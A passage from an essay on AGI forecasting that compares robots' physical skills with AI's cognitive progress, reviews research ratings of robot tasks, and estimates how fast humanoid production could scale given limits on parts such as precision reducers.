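The essay also warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robots. Computer vision used to be a standard example of a skill too old and refined for machines to copy. Then object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out before Moravec's book appeared. Robot hands could improve in a similar way at any time.

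The objection is right about the general slogan, but Erdil's version is harder to dismiss because he named the jobs in advance. But the essay suggests a rival explanation that fits the same successes. Machines may do well wherever they can get quick, accurate feedback on millions of attempts, as in mathematics and code but not in law. If a skill is ancient but easy to check, such as picking up objects in a warehouse, Erdil's reasoning suggests that machines would master it late, while the feedback account suggests they would master it early.

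### What robots can do

Warehouse picking is one of the most advanced things robots do. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on 14 tasks for the research group Epoch AI, counting only robots that act without human control.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
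| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking items in a warehouse; manoeuvring underwater |

Feedback alone doesn't explain this ranking, since a dropped plate is as obvious as a dropped parcel. Rivière and Denain explain it by arguing that robots work where the surroundings are controlled or small errors do no harm. A robot can safely be ten centimetres off its path when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Warehouse operators can arrange the building around the robot, but people don't arrange kitchens that way. The main obstacle Rivière and Denain identify is transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects and places that were not in its training, and most demonstrations don't test it.

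By this assessment, robots were a long way from passing Marcus's cooking test. They had made omelettes and peanut butter sandwiches, but only specialised kitchen machines had made pasta or a salad. In the best cooking demonstrations, a person had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Robots were only a little better at pouring water. One humanoid could pick up a watering can, walk to a plant and pour, but it wet the leaves and the floor as well as the soil.

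The results for folding laundry looked much better. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans, and one of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. It took at least five times as long as a person, but speed matters less if the owner is out.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the index found robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. This is compatible with 95% success on T-shirts, because developers choose which tasks to demonstrate, and a home also involves all the tasks they didn't choose.

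Experts have also been too pessimistic about particular skills. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges said he had "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers and cameras could do. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both by sight after training on more demonstrations. This weakens the case that robots need touch data, at least for tasks of this kind. But Rivière and Denain report that the robots' average success rate on the challenges was only about 52%, which is too unreliable to be of much use yet.

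Success rates are higher in more controlled settings. Rivière and Denain describe an uncut, hour-long demonstration in which a humanoid from the robot maker Figure sorted packages on a conveyor belt. The company put its accuracy at 95%, and the robot was about four times slower than a human worker. Roboticists told them that robots already working in warehouses exceed 99%. Closing that gap is ordinary engineering, but it can take years, and a warehouse is still a much easier place for a robot to work than a home.

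General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* describes a hypothetical system that can take control of a body it wasn't trained with, and these models are an early version of it.

Anthropic found that language models control robot arms much better through a specialised control model than directly. The language model acts as a supervisor, judging whether each movement the control model proposes is likely to fail. Earlier language models interfered so much that most of the control model's ability was lost. The best current ones preserve most of it, although the pair still does worse overall than the control model alone. On tasks that the control model can't do by itself, the strongest language models improve the result. A supervisor that reasons well seems to help most in new situations, where robots are weakest.

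### Whether both kinds of AGI will arrive together

Some roboticists expect robotic and disembodied AGI to arrive at roughly the same time because they think the engineering problems are converging. A chatbot that only answers questions works in a predictable world of files and programs. Once it starts dealing with customers or ordering deliveries, the results of its actions become uncertain, as they are for a robot closing its hand on a glass. Both systems have to estimate whether they can do a task, predict the results of an action before taking it, and improve from experience that is hard to grade. These roboticists also think the hardware is ready and that general-purpose robots could appear as suddenly as ChatGPT did.

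The argument gives good reason to expect methods to carry over to robotics, and they have. Rivière and Denain report that every leading company working on the hardest robot tasks now starts from a large pretrained model, as language developers do. But the two fields may not solve their shared problem at the same time. A software agent can often undo a mistake, but some physical mistakes, such as burning food, are irreversible. Language developers also had trillions of words to start from, whereas robot makers are still paying people to record movements.

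By late 2026, AI's cognitive abilities were clearly ahead of its physical ones. Language models had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that year, while robots were still watering the floor by mistake. This gap makes it unlikely that cognitive and physical AGI will arrive together if cognitive AGI comes by 2029. It is quite plausible that they will if cognitive AGI comes in 2035 or later, because roboticists would then have nine years or more to catch up, with increasingly capable AI to help them.

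If cognitive AGI arrives early, the most reasonable guess is that AGI capable of physical work will follow a few years later. The Metaculus median, for a definition that includes assembling a model car, is 2033, which implies a gap of about four years for someone who expects cognitive AGI in 2029. A gap of decades, like Lee's, requires robotics to stay slow even after AI systems can do robotics research.

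### How quickly factories could build the robots

A single robot that could do any physical job would meet most definitions of AGI that include physical work. Morris and colleagues recommend judging AGI by what a system could do, not by how widely people use it. Replacement AI is harder to achieve because it must be cheap enough to make human labour economically obsolete, which would take an enormous number of robots.

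Denain and Rivière (2026) report in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but they don't trust the trend because customers bought most of these robots for research or marketing. In their scenario, robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand becomes almost unlimited. Manufacturers would then spend much of 2028 building factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and more than two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months.

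Most parts are plentiful. The tightest limit is on precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The authors' typical humanoid needs six of the planetary type and four of the cycloidal type, and the world makes about 3 million and 2 million a year:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That is some 30 times the output of 2025, even if every reducer went to humanoids. Suppliers could expand fairly quickly, because reducers need far less precision than computer chips. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Dexterous hands would make these numbers harder to reach, since Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand. But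 a robot mechanic doesn't have to look like a person, and factories already make about 570,000 robot arms a year.

Billions of people do physical work. If robot production reaches 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and stays there, building the first billion robots would take a century. If output kept doubling every year, it would take about six years, until early 2037. Both figures leave out robots that help build other robots. Denain and Rivière set that possibility aside, along with superintelligent AI running the factories, but they expect robots to speed up production once the first few waves are at work.
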